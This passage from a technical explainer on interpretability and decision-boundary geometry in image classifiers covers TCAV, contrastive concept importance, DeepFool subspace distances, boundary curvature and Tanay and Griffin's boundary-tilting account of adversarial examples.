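Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The score for grade 1 was sensitive to a kind of lesion that doctors associate with higher grades, and the network often gave grade 2 to eyes that were grade 1. These two findings may well be connected, but TCAV cannot establish that they are. The lesion raises the grade 1 logit, and it pushes an eye towards grade 2 only if it raises the grade 2 logit more.

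Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, measure the effect on the margin directly. Their method, published in July 2026, starts by finding concepts without labels. They run crops of one class's images through the network and stack the feature vectors into a matrix A, which they factorise as

A ≈ UWᵀ.

Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U holds the amounts of the concepts in one crop. Neither matrix may contain negative numbers, so each feature vector is approximately a sum of concepts with nothing subtracted. For a new image, the method keeps W fixed and finds the amounts u that best reconstruct the image's features. A person must look at example crops to decide what each concept represents.

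The next step shares out the margin among the concepts. Let M(u) = z_a − z_b be the margin of a target class a over a rival class b, called the foil, computed from the rebuilt features. Visser and colleagues use integrated gradients, which start with every concept at zero, raise all of them together to their actual amounts, and add up each concept's effect along the way:

C_i = u_i ∫₀¹ ∂M(αu)/∂u_i dα.

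If only a linear head follows the layer, the derivative is constant and the integral is easy. With v_i for the i-th concept direction and w_a and w_b for the two classes' weights,

C_i = u_i (w_a − w_b)·v_i.

Each concept's value is the slope from the step formula multiplied by the amount of the concept. A positive value supports the target and a negative value supports the foil. The values add up to the rebuilt margin minus the margin with no concepts present.

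Each value also splits into two parts, C_i = P_i + Q_i. P_i is the concept's contribution to the target logit, and Q_i is the negative of its contribution to the foil logit. The table gives invented values for a photograph of a beagle, with the English foxhound as the foil and no bias terms.

| Concept | P (beagle logit) | Q (minus foxhound logit) | C (margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hound-like head | 6 | −6 | 0 |
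| White legs | 1.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Short legs | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The beagle logit is 8.5 and the foxhound logit is 8, so the margin is 0.5. Removing the hound-like head lowers the logits to 2.5 and 2 but leaves the margin at 0.5. The head contributes most of each logit but cancels out of the margin, as the tag does in the comparison of "horse" with "dog". It can still affect the decision through a third class. If another class had a logit of 5 that did not depend on the head, removing the head would make that class the prediction.

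The TCAV score for white legs is more misleading. With a linear head, white legs would get the highest possible score for "beagle" because they raise the beagle logit. But they raise the foxhound logit by twice as much, so removing them would increase the margin from 0.5 to 2.

Visser and colleagues found both patterns in a ResNet-50 image classifier, using ten concepts taken from beagle images. One concept strongly affected the beagle score overall but did much less to separate beagles from foxhounds. Another strongly favoured the foxhound, although it came from beagle images. Several had large effects on both logits that partly cancelled. The network confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and for that pair more of the ten concepts raised the beagle logit while barely raising, or even lowering, the ridgeback logit. The researchers suggest that the network confuses beagles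 and foxhounds because it has fewer concepts that separate them.

They checked the rankings by deleting concepts in two ways. The first sets a concept's amount to zero and rebuilds the features. With a linear head, this test is partly circular, because the rebuilt margin must change by exactly −C_i. The second is a more independent check, because it keeps the network's original features and removes their component along the concept direction. Across 202 class pairs, deleting the two top-ranked concepts the second way changed the margin in the predicted direction by more than deleting random concepts did. The advantage over an ordinary single-class ranking was clearest for concepts that support the foil, as expected, since the ordinary ranking does not depend on the foil.

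The deletions were not very selective when the two classes were similar. Deleting the top two concepts for beagle against foxhound also changed how the network scored dogs relative to everything else. When the foil was less similar, the effect tended to be more specific to the pair.

Rebuilding the features also loses information, so Visser and colleagues advise trusting the order and sign of the values more than their size. Because the concepts come from the target class alone, a property common in foxhounds but rare in beagle photographs could be missing from the list.

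*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by changing the network. It inserts a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary atoms all classes share, and passes only the reconstructed features to later layers. Those layers are designed to make each logit an exact sum of concept contributions. In one photograph of basketball that the network labelled "volleyball", concepts for a ball, jerseys, limbs and a person in a shirt contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits, while two other concepts contributed to only one logit each.

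This reduced accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%, but the explanation applies to the altered network and may not hold for the original. An exact sum also can't be used to predict what happens when a concept is removed, because the weights in the sum depend on the image, so removing one concept can change the contributions of the others.

### When the network is sensitive to a vector but does not use the concept

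All of these methods work only if the vector represents the right concept. If two concepts occur together in the example pictures, a probe for one will usually detect the other too. Suppose the features are t, for triangle shape, and r, for redness, and the margin for the class "triangle" is 4t − 2, which does not depend on colour. To get a vector for "red", a researcher compares pictures of red triangles, with features (1, 1), with pictures of blue squares, with features (0, 0).

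The probe that stays as far as possible from both groups has the boundary t + r = 1 and the normal (0.71, 0.71). The margin's gradient is (4, 0), so its derivative along the "red" vector is 4 × 0.71, or about 2.8, at every input. Under TCAV, every image would count as sensitive to red. Repeating the test with more pictures of the same kind would give the same result, so the significance test would not detect the error. A classifier with a margin of 4r − 2, which uses only colour, would also have a derivative of 2.8.

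Adding red squares and blue triangles to the examples would fix this error. The probe's boundary would move to r = 0.5, its normal would be (0, 1), and the derivative for the shape classifier would be zero. Even with balanced examples, a probe's weights can differ from the concept direction for other reasons, as in the earlier lighting example.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this error in *Explaining Explainability*. They trained networks on generated images of simple shapes to detect classes such as striped triangles. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for the striped triangle class in several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" also had a high score.

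Nicolson and colleagues think the network probably did not use colour, because it recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. This is some evidence, but as with the horses and their tags, accuracy cannot show whether the network used colour if only triangles are red. Striped red squares would be a better test. The researchers also recommend comparing the concept vectors with one another. In a third dataset, where red and triangle always occurred together, the two vectors were almost as similar as repeated estimates of the same concept's vector.

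Estimating the effects of several concepts jointly fits the definition of reliance, because it measures how the score changes when one concept changes and the rest stay fixed. Bai and colleagues give an example in which the score is x₁ + x₂, concept A is x₁, and concept B is x₁ + 0.1x₂. The gradients for A and B are 1 and about 1.09 when estimated separately, but −9 and 10 when estimated jointly. Both answers are correct, but they describe different changes. Raising A by one unit while B stays fixed requires x₂ to fall by 10, which may never happen in real data.

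On the bird photographs, the joint version found only 31% of the birds' attributes, compared with 98% for separate gradients, so Bai and colleagues prefer to treat concepts separately. But the labels cover only which attributes are present, so we can't tell from this result which version better describes what the classifier relies on.

Concept vectors also vary with choices that have little to do with the concept, such as the layer used. In the shapes network, Nicolson and colleagues found that "cross" had a positive influence on one class when measured in one layer and a negative influence when measured in the next, although probes detected the shape concepts with over 93% accuracy in every layer. Most combinations of concept and class were more consistent, but for 14% of them in an ImageNet network and 23% in the shapes network, at least a quarter of the layers showed an effect in the opposite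 direction from the majority.

The position of a concept in the example images can also affect its score. For the class "striped triangles on the left", vectors trained on stripes at the left of the picture had high scores, while vectors trained on stripes at the right were often not significant. This difference was real, because the class depended on position. But a researcher whose striped examples all happened to be on the right could wrongly conclude that the network ignores stripes.

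The comparison set can change what a concept vector represents. In a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, probes for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison pictures were random. Using pictures that lacked the structure in question raised accuracy to 60–75%. However, the vectors for regular and irregular blood vessels, which should point in opposing directions, then became more similar to each other than to any other concept's vector. Both probes had probably learned to detect whether vessels were present at all. Although many of the resulting TCAV scores agreed across layers and matched medical knowledge, Nicolson and colleagues concluded that nobody should interpret them.

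The slope doesn't account for how much a concept varies in real data, even when the concept vector is perfect, as the train example showed. So ranking concepts by slope can put them in the wrong order. A concept with a slope of 5 that varies by 0.1 between photographs can change the margin by 0.5, while one with a slope of 0.5 that varies by 10 can change it by 5.

Contrastive concept importance includes the amount of each concept, measured from zero. If every photograph of a class has between 1.9 and 2.1 units of a concept with a slope of 3, the concept's importance is about 6, but its variation within the class can change the margin by at most 0.6.

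## Measuring distance to the boundary one direction at a time

Another way to find out what a classifier uses is to measure how long a step in a given direction must be to change the prediction, which the slope alone does not determine. If a short step is enough, the classifier uses that direction to tell classes apart, whereas it barely uses a direction that requires a very long step. In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues applied this idea by choosing sets of directions, measuring the distance to the boundary within each set, and comparing the results.

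### Distance within a subspace

A subspace is the set of all steps that combine a chosen list of directions. The boundary distance within a subspace S is the length of the shortest step in S that changes the predicted class. If the boundary is flat, with logit margin g and normal w, only the part of w that lies in S helps to cross it, so

distance within S = |g| / ||P_S w||,

where P_S w is the projection of w onto S. When S contains every direction, this is the ordinary distance formula. When S contains a single direction v of length 1, it becomes |g| / |w·v|, the size of the step d* in the train example.

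In the example of the horse and the tag, the distance was 5/3 along shape, 5/4 along the tag and 1 over both together. When the boundary is flat and the directions are perpendicular, 1/distance² for the directions together is the sum of its values for each direction, here 9/25 + 16/25 = 1. Adding directions to a subspace can therefore only shorten the distance, so it is unfair to compare a large subspace with a small one by distance.

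Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated the size of this effect for random subspaces. On average, w has m/d of its squared length in a random subspace with m of the d input dimensions, so the distance to the boundary within that subspace is about √(d/m) times the shortest distance in the full space. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a step in a single random direction typically has to be hundreds of times longer than the shortest step to reach the boundary. With 1% of the dimensions, the factor is only about 10. The estimate is accurate when m is in the hundreds, but distances along single random directions vary a lot. The estimate also holds for curved boundaries if they bend gently enough, and smaller subspaces require gentler bending.

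### How DeepFool finds the distance

For a network, the distance has to come from a search such as DeepFool, which repeats the first-order step until the class changes. From a point x, each step is

r = −g(x) ∇g(x) / ||∇g(x)||².

With more than two classes, DeepFool computes this step for every rival class at each point and takes the shortest, so the class it moves toward can change from one step to the next. The points can converge to the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the total step by 2%.

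In the DeepFool paper's tests, DeepFool's steps were about a fifth as long as those of the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes one step using only the signs of the gradient. They were also slightly shorter than those of a much slower optimisation method. For two ImageNet networks, DeepFool's average step was 0.2–0.3% of the image's length as a vector.

Replacing ∇g with its projection P_S∇g in both places in the formula keeps the search inside a subspace S. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used this restricted version of DeepFool and, where necessary, refined the result with a binary search along the direction it found. They let pixel values leave their valid range because they wanted to locate the boundary rather than produce plausible images. As with ordinary DeepFool, the result is an upper limit on the distance, so a large value could mean that the boundary is far away or that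 the search missed a closer point on it.

### One useful direction among a hundred

The method's first test used artificial data, where the right answer was known. Each of 10,000 training examples had 100 coordinates. One direction separated the two classes, and the other 99 contained random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A random rotation mixed the coordinates, so the useful direction did not coincide with any single input. The network had 10 hidden layers of 500 neurons and reached 100% test accuracy. As a control, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the same kind of data.

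| Subspace | Dimensions | Network: median distance (5th–95th percentile) | Logistic regression: median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The useful direction | 1 | 2.50 (1.74–3.22) | 2.49 |
| Everything perpendicular to it | 99 | 12.36 (4.85–31.60) | 38.3 |
| A small perpendicular subspace | 3 | 102.0 (30.68–229.5) | 193.0 |
| A small random subspace | 3 | 27.90 (17.21–80.61) | 12.1 |

The data description places the classes at +5 and −5, so a boundary halfway between them would be 5 away from each. But the measured distance is 2.50, which the paper describes as half the feature size. This distance and the logistic regression's 2.49 would be consistent with classes that are 5 apart in total. The discrepancy doesn't affect the contrast between directions.

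The network relies on the useful direction in the sense defined at the start. A step of 2.5 covers half the gap between the classes, so real examples often differ by that much. Along any one noise direction, a step of 12.36 is more than 12 standard deviations, and real data would almost never vary that much. A distance of 12 would be hard to interpret without comparing it with the spread of the data.

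Even the linear control, logistic regression, has a finite distance to the boundary in the noise directions. With a limited number of examples, some noise correlates with the labels by chance, and training gives it a little weight. For a simple linear classifier, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues prove that these chance weights shrink relative to the useful one as the number of examples grows. The network's boundary was roughly three times closer in the noise directions than the logistic regression's, so the network ignored the noise less completely. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the network may have built a more complicated boundary.

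The two small subspaces have the same number of dimensions, so comparing their distances is fair. The random one gives a much shorter distance because, like nearly every random subspace, it contains a small component of the useful direction. A researcher who measured only random subspaces would get similar distances for all of them and could miss that the classifier relies almost entirely on one direction.

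### Frequency bands in photographs

For real images, the useful directions aren't known, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. They measured the distance to the boundary within blocks of neighbouring frequencies, from the lowest to the highest.

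On MNIST and ImageNet, the distance was small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, the distance was much more even across the bands, which suggests that those networks also use fine detail. When the researchers repeated the measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random perpendicular directions, the contrast between subspaces disappeared, as expected from the result of Fawzi and colleagues. The method therefore works only if the chosen directions align with the features the network uses.

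Frequency bands also don't correspond to individual concepts. The outline of a horse has both low and high frequencies, and so does a source tag with sharp lettering, so a classifier with a short distance to the boundary at low frequencies could rely on either. To test whether it relies on a particular concept, a researcher would have to measure the distance along that concept's own direction, in feature space or in pixels. In one of the published reviews of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, the reviewer wrote that the study's main limitation was that it tested only frequency directions on real data.

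### Changing the data to see whether the boundary follows

The pattern on MNIST and ImageNet might reflect the design of the networks rather than the data, since convolutional networks might respond weakly to fine detail. To check, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained the same kinds of network from scratch. The swap is reversible, so it loses no information, but it turns broad shapes into fine texture.

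The distances changed with the data. On the swapped MNIST and ImageNet images, the networks had short distances at high frequencies and long ones at low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the change was hard to see because the original pattern was already nearly even. Test accuracy on MNIST stayed at 99.3%, but on ImageNet it fell from 76.2% to 68.1%, which may be partly because the researchers stopped the swapped run early to save computing time. The new pattern was not an exact mirror image of the old one, so the design probably has some influence, though clearly not enough to explain the original pattern.

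In a second experiment, the researchers removed information instead of moving it. They trained networks on a low-pass version of CIFAR-10 that kept only the lower half of the frequencies in each dimension. The images look almost unchanged to a person. The networks' distances to the boundary were very long at the missing frequencies. The table gives test accuracy for each combination of training and test data.

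| Network | Trained on original, tested on original | Trained on original, tested on low-pass | Trained on low-pass, tested on original | Trained on low-pass, tested on low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.4% | 61.4% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 47.0% | 85.5% | 84.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.0% | 27.45% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

The paper's main text reports only the most extreme of the three results, 27.45%, but all three networks trained on the original images lost at least 28 percentage points when fine detail was removed. This is more direct evidence of reliance than a distance, because the researchers changed one part of the input and the decisions changed. The main doubt is whether images altered this way stay within the range of real data. The CIFAR-10 training images include high frequencies, so an image with none is unusual for these networks, although blurred photographs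 outside the dataset come close to having none.

Training without the fine detail lowered accuracy on the original test images by only 3 to 5 points. In *Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) therefore call the high-frequency features redundant. A network can do nearly as well without them, but it may come to depend on them if they are in the training data. The researchers say they cannot explain why networks use features that aren't needed.

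The effect is also reversible. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 on a mixture of low-pass images and high-pass images, which keep only the highest frequencies. It classified 86.6% of the low-pass and 57.3% of the high-pass test images correctly. After 30 more epochs on the low-pass images alone, its accuracy on high-pass images fell to 10%, which is chance, and its distances to the boundary at high frequencies became long. When the researchers added the high-pass images back, those distances became short again and accuracy on high-pass images rose to 59.1%.

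In all these experiments, the researchers changed the data but kept the type of network and the training method the same. This supports the causal conclusion that the features in the training data determine where the boundary is close. A correlation between informative frequencies and short distances would be much weaker evidence, because the network's design could produce both. One reviewer of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues at first found the causal claim weakly supported, and asked whether DeepFool's error might depend on how informative a direction is. After the researchers replied, the reviewer considered the causal concern "reasonably alleviated" but still saw possible confounding factors. The accuracy results help address the concern about DeepFool's error because they don't depend on DeepFool.

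The data can contain useful information in a direction even when the distance to the boundary is long. The standard MNIST networks had long distances at high frequencies, yet a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST images without their low frequencies reached 98.7% accuracy on similarly filtered test images. The fine detail was therefore enough to identify nearly every digit, although the standard networks barely used it.

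### A switch between two features

Another artificial dataset had two features, either of which was enough for perfect accuracy. Along the first, the two classes were on opposite sides of zero, so a single flat boundary could separate them. Along the second, the classes alternated in 12 groups, each 10 units from the next, so a network using only this feature needed 11 boundaries. The researchers kept the second feature fixed and varied the size ε of the first.

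When ε was below 0.2, the network was almost insensitive to the first feature and separated the classes with the alternating pattern. Above 0.5, it changed abruptly and used only the first feature. The result was the same with other random starting points. The switch was clear from the distances along the two directions but not from test accuracy, which was 100% throughout.

The switch also shows that training doesn't simply put the boundary as far as possible from the data. With the alternating pattern, the boundary could be 5 units from every example, but just above the switch, the network learned a boundary no more than about 0.5 units away. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training is biased toward boundaries that let a straight path connect examples of the same class without leaving its region, but they say other biases could have the same effect.

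### How adversarial training moves the boundary

Small changes to the training examples can also alter which features a network uses. Adversarial training relies on this. At each step, an attack slightly changes the training images to make the network misclassify them, and the network learns to give the changed images their original labels.

Adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary on all three image datasets, most of all at high frequencies. This is surprising because, on CIFAR-10, the changes made to images during training were almost entirely at low frequencies. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also stopped using high-frequency features that the ordinary network had used. So training against steps in one set of directions can make a network ignore features in perpendicular directions. The adversarially trained network classified 82.9% of unaltered test images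 correctly, compared with 93.0% for the ordinary network.

Altering a few training examples is enough to move the boundary near them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a trained ResNet-18, replaced 100 of its CIFAR-10 training images with versions altered by DeepFool, and trained it a little longer. The boundary moved much farther from those 100 images in the direction of the alteration. It changed far less around 1,000 unaltered images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%. We may therefore learn little about the boundary elsewhere from a distance measured at one input.

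### Fifty directions around one image

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (November 2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues derive the directions from the network. They search for the shortest step that changes the predicted class, then repeatedly search for the shortest such step perpendicular to all the previous ones. They found 50 of these directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images.

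The table shows how accuracy falls as the maximum step along the 1st and 10th of these directions gets longer. The adversarially trained network learned from steps of length up to 0.5. With no step, the accuracies are 95.3% and 90.8%.

| Longest step allowed | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
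|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |

For the ordinary network, a step of 0.25 along the 10th direction still changes most predictions. The distance to the boundary grows more and more slowly for later directions. Paiton and colleagues also tried random combinations of the 50 directions and found that the boundary was usually close along those too. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie behind narrow spikes in the boundary.

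For a linear classifier with ten classes, the boundary normals span at most nine dimensions, so the search would find at most nine directions. It found 50, so the boundary's normal must change considerably around each image.

Paiton and colleagues measured this bending directly. The curvature of a boundary in a direction is the inverse of the radius of the circle that fits it best there, so a flat boundary has a curvature of zero. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. It curved much more within the subspaces the search had found than within random ones. This helps reconcile the 50 directions with the results of Fawzi and colleagues, which assume low curvature but concern random subspaces.

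Adversarial training made the boundary flatter as well as more distant. It affected distance and curvature more than the choice of network or test accuracy did. It also changed which classes were nearby. The classes reached along the 50 directions became more varied for eight of the ten original classes in one network design and for six in the other. Since reliance depends on the pair of classes, an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one may need different comparisons.

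Unlike Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, Paiton and colleagues required every altered image to have valid pixel values. Many earlier studies had met this requirement by clipping, which sets any value outside the valid range to the nearest valid one. Clipping changes the direction of a step. When Paiton and colleagues checked two earlier methods on 100 MNIST images, they found that no pair of steps meant to be perpendicular was exactly perpendicular.

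Their own restriction also has drawbacks. For some random combinations of directions, the boundary lay outside the valid range, and they excluded these from the reported distances. This removed up to 60% of combinations for the ordinary network, so the typical distances are probably too short. On MNIST, where most pixels are already close to black or white, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of images. The curvature measurements also required networks with smooth activation functions, which are less common than piecewise linear ones.

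This kind of search finds directions in which the boundary is close, but it doesn't identify the features involved. The 50 directions differ from image to image and have no labels. With frequency bands, a researcher knows in advance what each direction represents, but the bands may not match what the network uses.

### How much boundary there is near the data

Burfitt and colleagues (March 2026) measured the amount of boundary in a region instead of the distance to it. If the boundary is a smooth surface of size A, the points within a small distance ε of it fill a volume of about 2εA. They therefore sampled 100,000 random points in a region and measured the share for which a small adversarial step changed the class. The attack sometimes misses a nearby boundary, so the measured share tends to be too low.

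They concentrated on two regions, one around the training images and the other around points on the boundary between classes. They found these boundary points by drawing a line between two training images with different labels and repeatedly halving it. They then varied dropout, which switches off a random share of a layer's units during training to reduce overfitting.

In convolutional networks, the amount of boundary near the training images was lowest at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. This held on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The amount of boundary between the classes generally rose with dropout, though on CIFAR-10 the rise was slight and noisy. Fully connected networks followed no single pattern, and on MNIST the trend between the classes reversed when the researchers changed the optimiser.

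These results link the shape of the boundary to how well a network generalises, at least for convolutional networks. But a volume combines the distances to the boundary in all directions, so it cannot show whether the boundary depends on the horse or the tag.

### Units and norms

Distance depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the length of a step. Most of the distances above are Euclidean, but Burfitt and colleagues used the maximum norm, which counts only the largest change to any single coordinate. For a flat boundary, the distance in that norm is |g| divided by the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. In the horse example it is 5/7, or about 0.71, compared with a Euclidean distance of 1.

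Burfitt and colleagues argue that the choice of norm makes little difference to their measurements. For a randomly oriented flat boundary in many dimensions, the ratio of the two distances is almost constant, so changing the norm rescales all the distances by about the same factor. The argument doesn't extend to comparisons between features, because some features cover far more pixels than others.

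Suppose a classifier changes its decision if 100 pixels of a source tag each change by 0.5, or if 10,000 pixels of background each change by 0.1. The Euclidean lengths of these changes are 5 and 10, so the boundary is closer along the tag. In the maximum norm, the lengths are 0.5 and 0.1, so the boundary is closer along the background. The choice of norm can therefore reverse a ranking of features by distance for the same classifier.

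The distance also depends on the units of the input. Doubling the scale of one coordinate doubles the distance along it, even if the classifier's weights are rescaled to keep every prediction the same. For a single direction, dividing the distance by the spread of real data along that direction removes the dependence on both the unit and the norm. If the tag's pixels normally vary by 1 between photographs and the background's by 0.05, only the tag varies enough to flip the decision.

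## Adversarial examples from a tilted boundary

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier changes its decision but a person would not. Attackers usually look for the shortest step to the boundary, even if real data never vary in that direction. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, use this fact to explain how a classifier can be accurate on natural images while almost every image is a tiny step from another class. They develop the theory for linear classifiers and offer it as a hypothesis for deep networks.

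### Why linearity in high dimension is not enough

At the time, the usual explanation came from Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014. Suppose a linear classifier has n inputs, its weights have average size m, and an attacker may change each input by at most ε. Raising the inputs with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, each by ε, increases the score by εmn. With enough pixels, invisible changes therefore add up to a large change in the score.

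Tanay and Griffin reply that the score also grows with n. If an image has 50 times as many pixels, with similar values and weights, the score and the attack's effect both become 50 times as large, so their ratio stays the same. They checked this with linear support vector machines (SVMs), which place a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. They trained one SVM to separate handwritten 3s from 7s in 28-by-28-pixel images, and another on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, the attack needed a step of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

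The extra dimensions are harmless in this experiment because the enlarged images only repeat the information in the small ones. The result would not hold if the new pixels contained noise and the classifier still gave them weights of the same size. The attack's effect would then grow, but the gap between the classes would not.

Tanay and Griffin also built a high-dimensional problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class gave the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. Moving an image with a black right half to the boundary turns that half grey, and moving it equally far beyond the boundary turns it white, so a person would agree with the classifier at every stage.

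The linear explanation also fails to account for why attacks on linear classifiers and deep networks look different. Fooling a linear classifier on 3s and 7s takes clearly visible changes, which roughly resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. The changes that fool deep networks on photographs are nearly invisible and look like noise.

### Mirror images and the angle of the boundary

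Tanay and Griffin define adversarial examples by reflecting images through the boundary. Let c be the boundary normal, scaled to length 1, and let d(x) be the distance from image x to the boundary, with a positive sign on one side and a negative sign on the other. The mirror image of x is

m(x) = x − 2d(x)c.

The mirror image of x lies as far from the boundary as x does, but on the other side. In the half-noise problem, the mirror image of a black-sided image is a white-sided image with the same noise. Tanay and Griffin define a classifier as free of adversarial examples only if the mirror images of each class are exactly the members of the other class.

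The mirror image of one class's average must then be the other class's average. Only one boundary achieves this. It lies halfway between the two averages, perpendicular to the line that joins them, and it belongs to the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average. Few real pairs of classes meet the full condition even with this boundary, so the definition is very strict. Tanay and Griffin therefore also measure how strong the adversarial examples are. If i and j are the averages of the two classes,

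strength = arctan( ||j − m(i)|| / ||i − m(i)|| ).

The strength is 0° if the mirror image of i is j. It approaches 90° if the mirror image barely differs from i, because a tiny change is then enough to reverse the score.

When the boundary passes through the midpoint between the averages, this formula gives a strength equal to δ, the angle between the boundary normal and the line from i to j. If each average is a distance a from the midpoint, then i is a cos δ from the boundary and 2a cos δ from its mirror image m(i). The points i, m(i) and j form a right-angled triangle whose longest side is 2a, so m(i) is 2a sin δ from j. The ratio in the formula is therefore tan δ, and the strength is δ. If the boundary is closer to one class's average than to the other's, the adversarial examples for the closer class are stronger.

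### Tilting the boundary without changing the labels

The angle δ can become very large with almost no effect on accuracy. Suppose the data vary mainly along a direction u, which runs from one class average to the other, and hardly at all along a perpendicular direction z. A boundary tilted by θ towards z has the score

u cos θ + z sin θ.

If z is the same for every image, the second term is zero and the first keeps its sign for any tilt below 90°, so no label changes. If z varies a little, some labels change. For a bell-shaped cloud of data centred on the boundary, Tanay and Griffin prove that tilting from θ₁ to θ₂ changes this share of labels:

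(1/π) [arctan(r tan θ₂) − arctan(r tan θ₁)],

where r is the standard deviation of z divided by that of u. To see why, stretch the z axis until the cloud is round. The stretching turns a tilt of θ into a tilt of arctan(r tan θ). In a round cloud, two lines through the centre disagree about a share of the points equal to the angle between them divided by 180°.

In their example, the variance of z is one millionth of the variance of u, so r is 0.001. The tilt increases from 9° to 81°. After stretching, these angles become about 0.009° and 0.36°. The difference divided by 180° is 0.2%, so only one label in 500 changes.

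The distance to the boundary changes far more. The table shows this for a class average at u = 1, z = 0, which is 1 unit from an untilted boundary.

| | Tilt of 9° | Tilt of 81° |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the normal on u | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Weight of the normal on z | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Shortest step to the boundary | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Step needed along u alone | 1 | 1 |
| Step needed along z alone | 6.3 | 0.16 |

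At 81°, the shortest step lowers u by 0.02 and changes z by about 0.15. The step is small for an attacker, but the change in z is about 155 standard deviations, so no natural image would differ from the average z by that much.

### When the normal points away from what the classifier uses

In this example, the boundary normal is a poor indicator of how much the classifier relies on each concept. At a tilt of 81°, the margin is about six times as steep along z as along u, so a concept sensitivity score would rank z first. But u has a standard deviation of 1 and z has one of 0.001, so natural variation typically moves the margin by 0.16 along u and by 0.001 along z. Setting z to zero in every image would change 0.2% of the labels, while setting u to zero would change about half, because the labels would then depend only on z.

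The classifier does rely on z for a few inputs. Changing z by up to three standard deviations can flip the classification of images whose u is within about 0.019 of zero, which is 1.5% of the data. For all other images, z would have to leave the range seen in real data. Dividing the distance to the boundary along each direction by the spread of the data in that direction ranks the two correctly, because the distance is then 1 standard deviation for u and 158 for z.

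A large weight on z could still matter if the data changed. Suppose a new camera added noise that raised the standard deviation of z to 0.16. The tilted classifier would then disagree with an untilted one on about 25% of images. The normal is therefore some indication of this risk, even though it is a misleading guide to how the classifier classifies the original data.

### How overfitting tilts the boundary

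A tilt can also improve accuracy, since the nearest-centroid boundary rarely has the lowest possible error. Tanay and Griffin therefore compare each boundary's angle δ with that of the most accurate linear boundary, and distinguish three types of adversarial example:

- Type 0 affects the nearest-centroid boundary itself, where δ is zero.
- Type 1 affects boundaries tilted no further than the most accurate one. The extra tilt may be the price of better accuracy.
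- Type 2 affects boundaries tilted further than the most accurate one. The extra tilt brings no benefit, because a less tilted boundary would do at least as well.

Overfitting can produce type 2, even though it seems easy to avoid. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-noise images with pure noise, so that no classifier could get an error below 2.5% on new data. With regularisation, a penalty that discourages an SVM from fitting every training example, the training error was 2.2% and the boundary deviated by only 3° from the nearest-centroid boundary. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted all the training images, including the pure-noise ones, and the deviation was 87°. Although this SVM was linear, its adversarial examples looked like those of deep networks, with faint noise that had no visible meaning.

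The 3s and 7s gave a similar result. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularisation in seven steps, the deviation grew from 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at the fourth step. After that, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the weights shifted towards directions in which the digits vary little. The SVM never used directions in which the digits do not vary at all, because those could not improve its fit to the training data.

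Regularisation no longer prevented strong adversarial examples when Tanay and Griffin whitened the images beforehand. Whitening, a common preprocessing step, rescales the data to vary equally in every direction. This greatly magnifies directions of tiny variance, so even a small weight on the whitened data becomes a huge weight on the original pixels. After whitening, the deviation was 90° to two decimal places and an adversarial change had a length of about 10⁻¹⁸, yet test error was only 1.5%, slightly better than without preprocessing. Strong adversarial examples therefore do not always come with worse test accuracy. For deep networks, where the regularisation penalty rarely applies directly to pixels, this makes overfitting a less complete explanation of adversarial examples than the main experiments suggest.

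### Weights left over from the start of training

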